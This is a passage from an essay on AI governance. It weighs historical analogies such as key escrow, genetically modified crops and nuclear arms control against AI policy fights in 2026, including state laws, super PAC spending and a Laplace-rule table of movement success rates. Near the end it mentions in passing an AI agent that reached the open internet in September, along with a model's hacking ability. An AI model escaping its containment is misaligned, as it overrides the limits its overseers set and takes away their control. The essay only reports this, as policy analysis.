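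The RAISE Act is a cleaner test, because the companies made their views known before the governor rewrote it, and the rewrite removed the power to block a release. The prediction fails for the local votes on data centres, where companies lost whole projects.

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, as the prediction about norms suggests, but this confirms only that promises are fragile. Testing the other half of the prediction requires a norm that engineers have built into an AI company's systems and that has had time to come under pressure. OpenAI's central system for halting jobs is a candidate, but it is too new to provide a test.

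OpenAI's response to the break-in fits the prediction about shocks, but the nuclear case shows the prediction's limits. The Baruch Plan was a detailed proposal that followed the shock of the atomic bomb, and it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Officials are more likely to take up a finished proposal than an unfinished one, but they may take up neither.

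Opponents began to reopen the state AI laws almost at once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has fought every federal attempt to override the states since December 2025. The state laws still stand. Somebody proposes to amend almost every controversial law, so this prediction can hardly fail unless it sets a deadline. A stricter version would be that opponents win a substantial change within five years, which nobody can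 check for SB 53 until the end of 2030.

A more general reason for caution is that anyone writing these predictions in late 2026 already knows how the AI events turned out and will tend to word them to fit what happened. Vermeer's forecast about moratoria deserves more credit because it came two years before the break-in.

### How little a few cases can prove

Vermeer quotes a line from the governance scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". A small calculation shows how serious the problem is. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will succeed next time when it has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts:

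(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With this rule, three successes in three attempts do not guarantee a fourth. The table applies the rule to two groups of demands. The counts are illustrative, because another historian could easily choose different cases or judge these differently.

| Demands | Cases | Succeeded | Estimated chance next time | 95% range |
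|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an industry ally | End key escrow; stop SOPA; keep modified food out of European supermarkets | 3 of 3 | 80% | 40–99% |
| Without one | Limit federal money for stem cell research; keep copyright law off the internet; keep modified crops out of American fields | 1 of 3 | 40% | 7–81% |

The estimates are far apart, but their ranges overlap from 40% to 81%. On these assumptions, there is about a one in 14 chance that demands without an ally actually succeed more often. That figure depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the first group also included the CLARITY Act, which the crypto industry wanted and the Senate refused, its estimate would fall to 67% and the chance would rise to one in six. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation fought in several of them and Silicon Valley companies were on the winning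 side in two.

Choosing famous movements overstates how often movements succeed. Suppose 40 movements with an industry ally made demands and 12 succeeded, a rate of 30%. If historians later wrote about three-quarters of the successes but only a quarter of the failures, the record would contain nine successes and seven failures, a rate of 56%. This bias probably affects movements with and without allies unequally, which would distort the comparison between them. A failed campaign with no company behind it produces few lawsuits, lobbying records or newspaper stories, so historians are especially likely to miss it. The record may therefore make movements without allies look more successful than they were.

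More cases would not fix this if people kept choosing them badly. Laplace's rule gives Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, a 92% chance of backing the winner based on all 93 races it claimed in 2026, but a 55% chance based on the 18 races that White classed as competitive. The larger sample is more misleading because it includes safe seats.

An even more basic problem with nuclear history, which Hatz found several scholars acknowledging, is that it happened only once and nobody can rerun it without the Baruch Plan. Writing down predictions before the events would be a better test for AI. The prediction about enacted rules, for example, implies that any AI safety law the new Congress passes by the end of 2028 will require disclosure and will not let officials block the release of a model. If Congress gives officials that power despite the companies' objections, the prediction is wrong.

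### Five differences, argued both ways

AI companies pay for both sides of the political fight. After the Manhattan primary, the winner, Micah Lasher, told the two companies behind the money that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in July and that Public First's non-profit had received $20 million from Anthropic earlier in the year. If both camps have rich allies, knowing that a demand has one does little to predict whether it will succeed. But industries have split before, as when banks fought Coinbase over payments to stablecoin holders and when European supermarkets abandoned the seed companies. The split also matters only for demands that some AI company supports. No leading company is paying for a campaign to ban superintelligence,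 so the earlier record is probably a fair guide to the prospects of a ban but a poor one to those of disclosure laws.

Unlike the opponents of key escrow and modified soy, members of the AI safety movement also founded or work in the companies that it wants to restrain. This lets the movement change a company's practice without persuading a legislature. The closest parallel, the scientists who paused their own gene-splicing in 1974, is favourable, and Vermeer counts it as a similarity that researchers in both fields raised the alarm themselves. But the risks of pausing are different. Paul Berg and his colleagues risked falling behind other academics for a year or two, whereas a company that stops training may lose its customers and investors. Having members inside the companies probably makes voluntary rules easier to adopt but no easier to keep.

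Very few companies can train the strongest models, which makes them easy for a regulator to find. The Commerce Department took Fable offline within hours, and NIH had similar power in 1976 because most biologists depended on its money. But the same companies hold the knowledge that a regulator needs. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on AI governance, notes that they increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise on which effective governance depends. Anthropic could remove much of the evidence from METR's report because METR had no other way to get it. The concentration also may not last. Hatz reports a weakness in proposals to control AI through its chips, as governments control uranium. Others can copy a released model without the hardware that trained it, and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent.

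The public has stronger views about AI than it ever had about key escrow. Sledge reports that by late October 2026 the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how he campaigned against the super PACs' money and won his state Senate race. If public feeling is the main difference between the two cases, European opposition to genetically modified crops is a better guide to AI than the encryption fight, and movements should expect to win more.

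There are two reasons to doubt the comparison with genetically modified food. British shoppers who refused modified soy gave up almost nothing, while people who refuse AI may lose a tool they use at work every day. Many voters are also most concerned about electricity bills, jobs and their children, and legislators can address those concerns without regulating the training of dangerous models. Public anger may therefore produce many AI laws without meeting the safety movement's main demands.

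AI is also developing faster than these technologies did. Hatz notes that researchers first compared AI with the discovery of fission, then moved on within a few years to comparisons with treaties and inspections. She suggests that the most relevant analogy may change before anyone has finished studying it. Vermeer describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its design but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, changing the design is expensive. Faster development leaves less time to learn the effects before that happens.

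However, rules can appear quickly, as the NIH guidelines did after the 1974 letter. Fast development also produces more shocks, and so more chances for a movement with a proposal ready. In 2026, officials and companies had to react to the hacking ability of Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the agent that reached the open internet in September. But each chance may pass before a legislature can act, which favors people who can decide within days. This happened in 2026, when the White House, the Commerce Department and the companies made the most important decisions about frontier models, and Congress made none of them.
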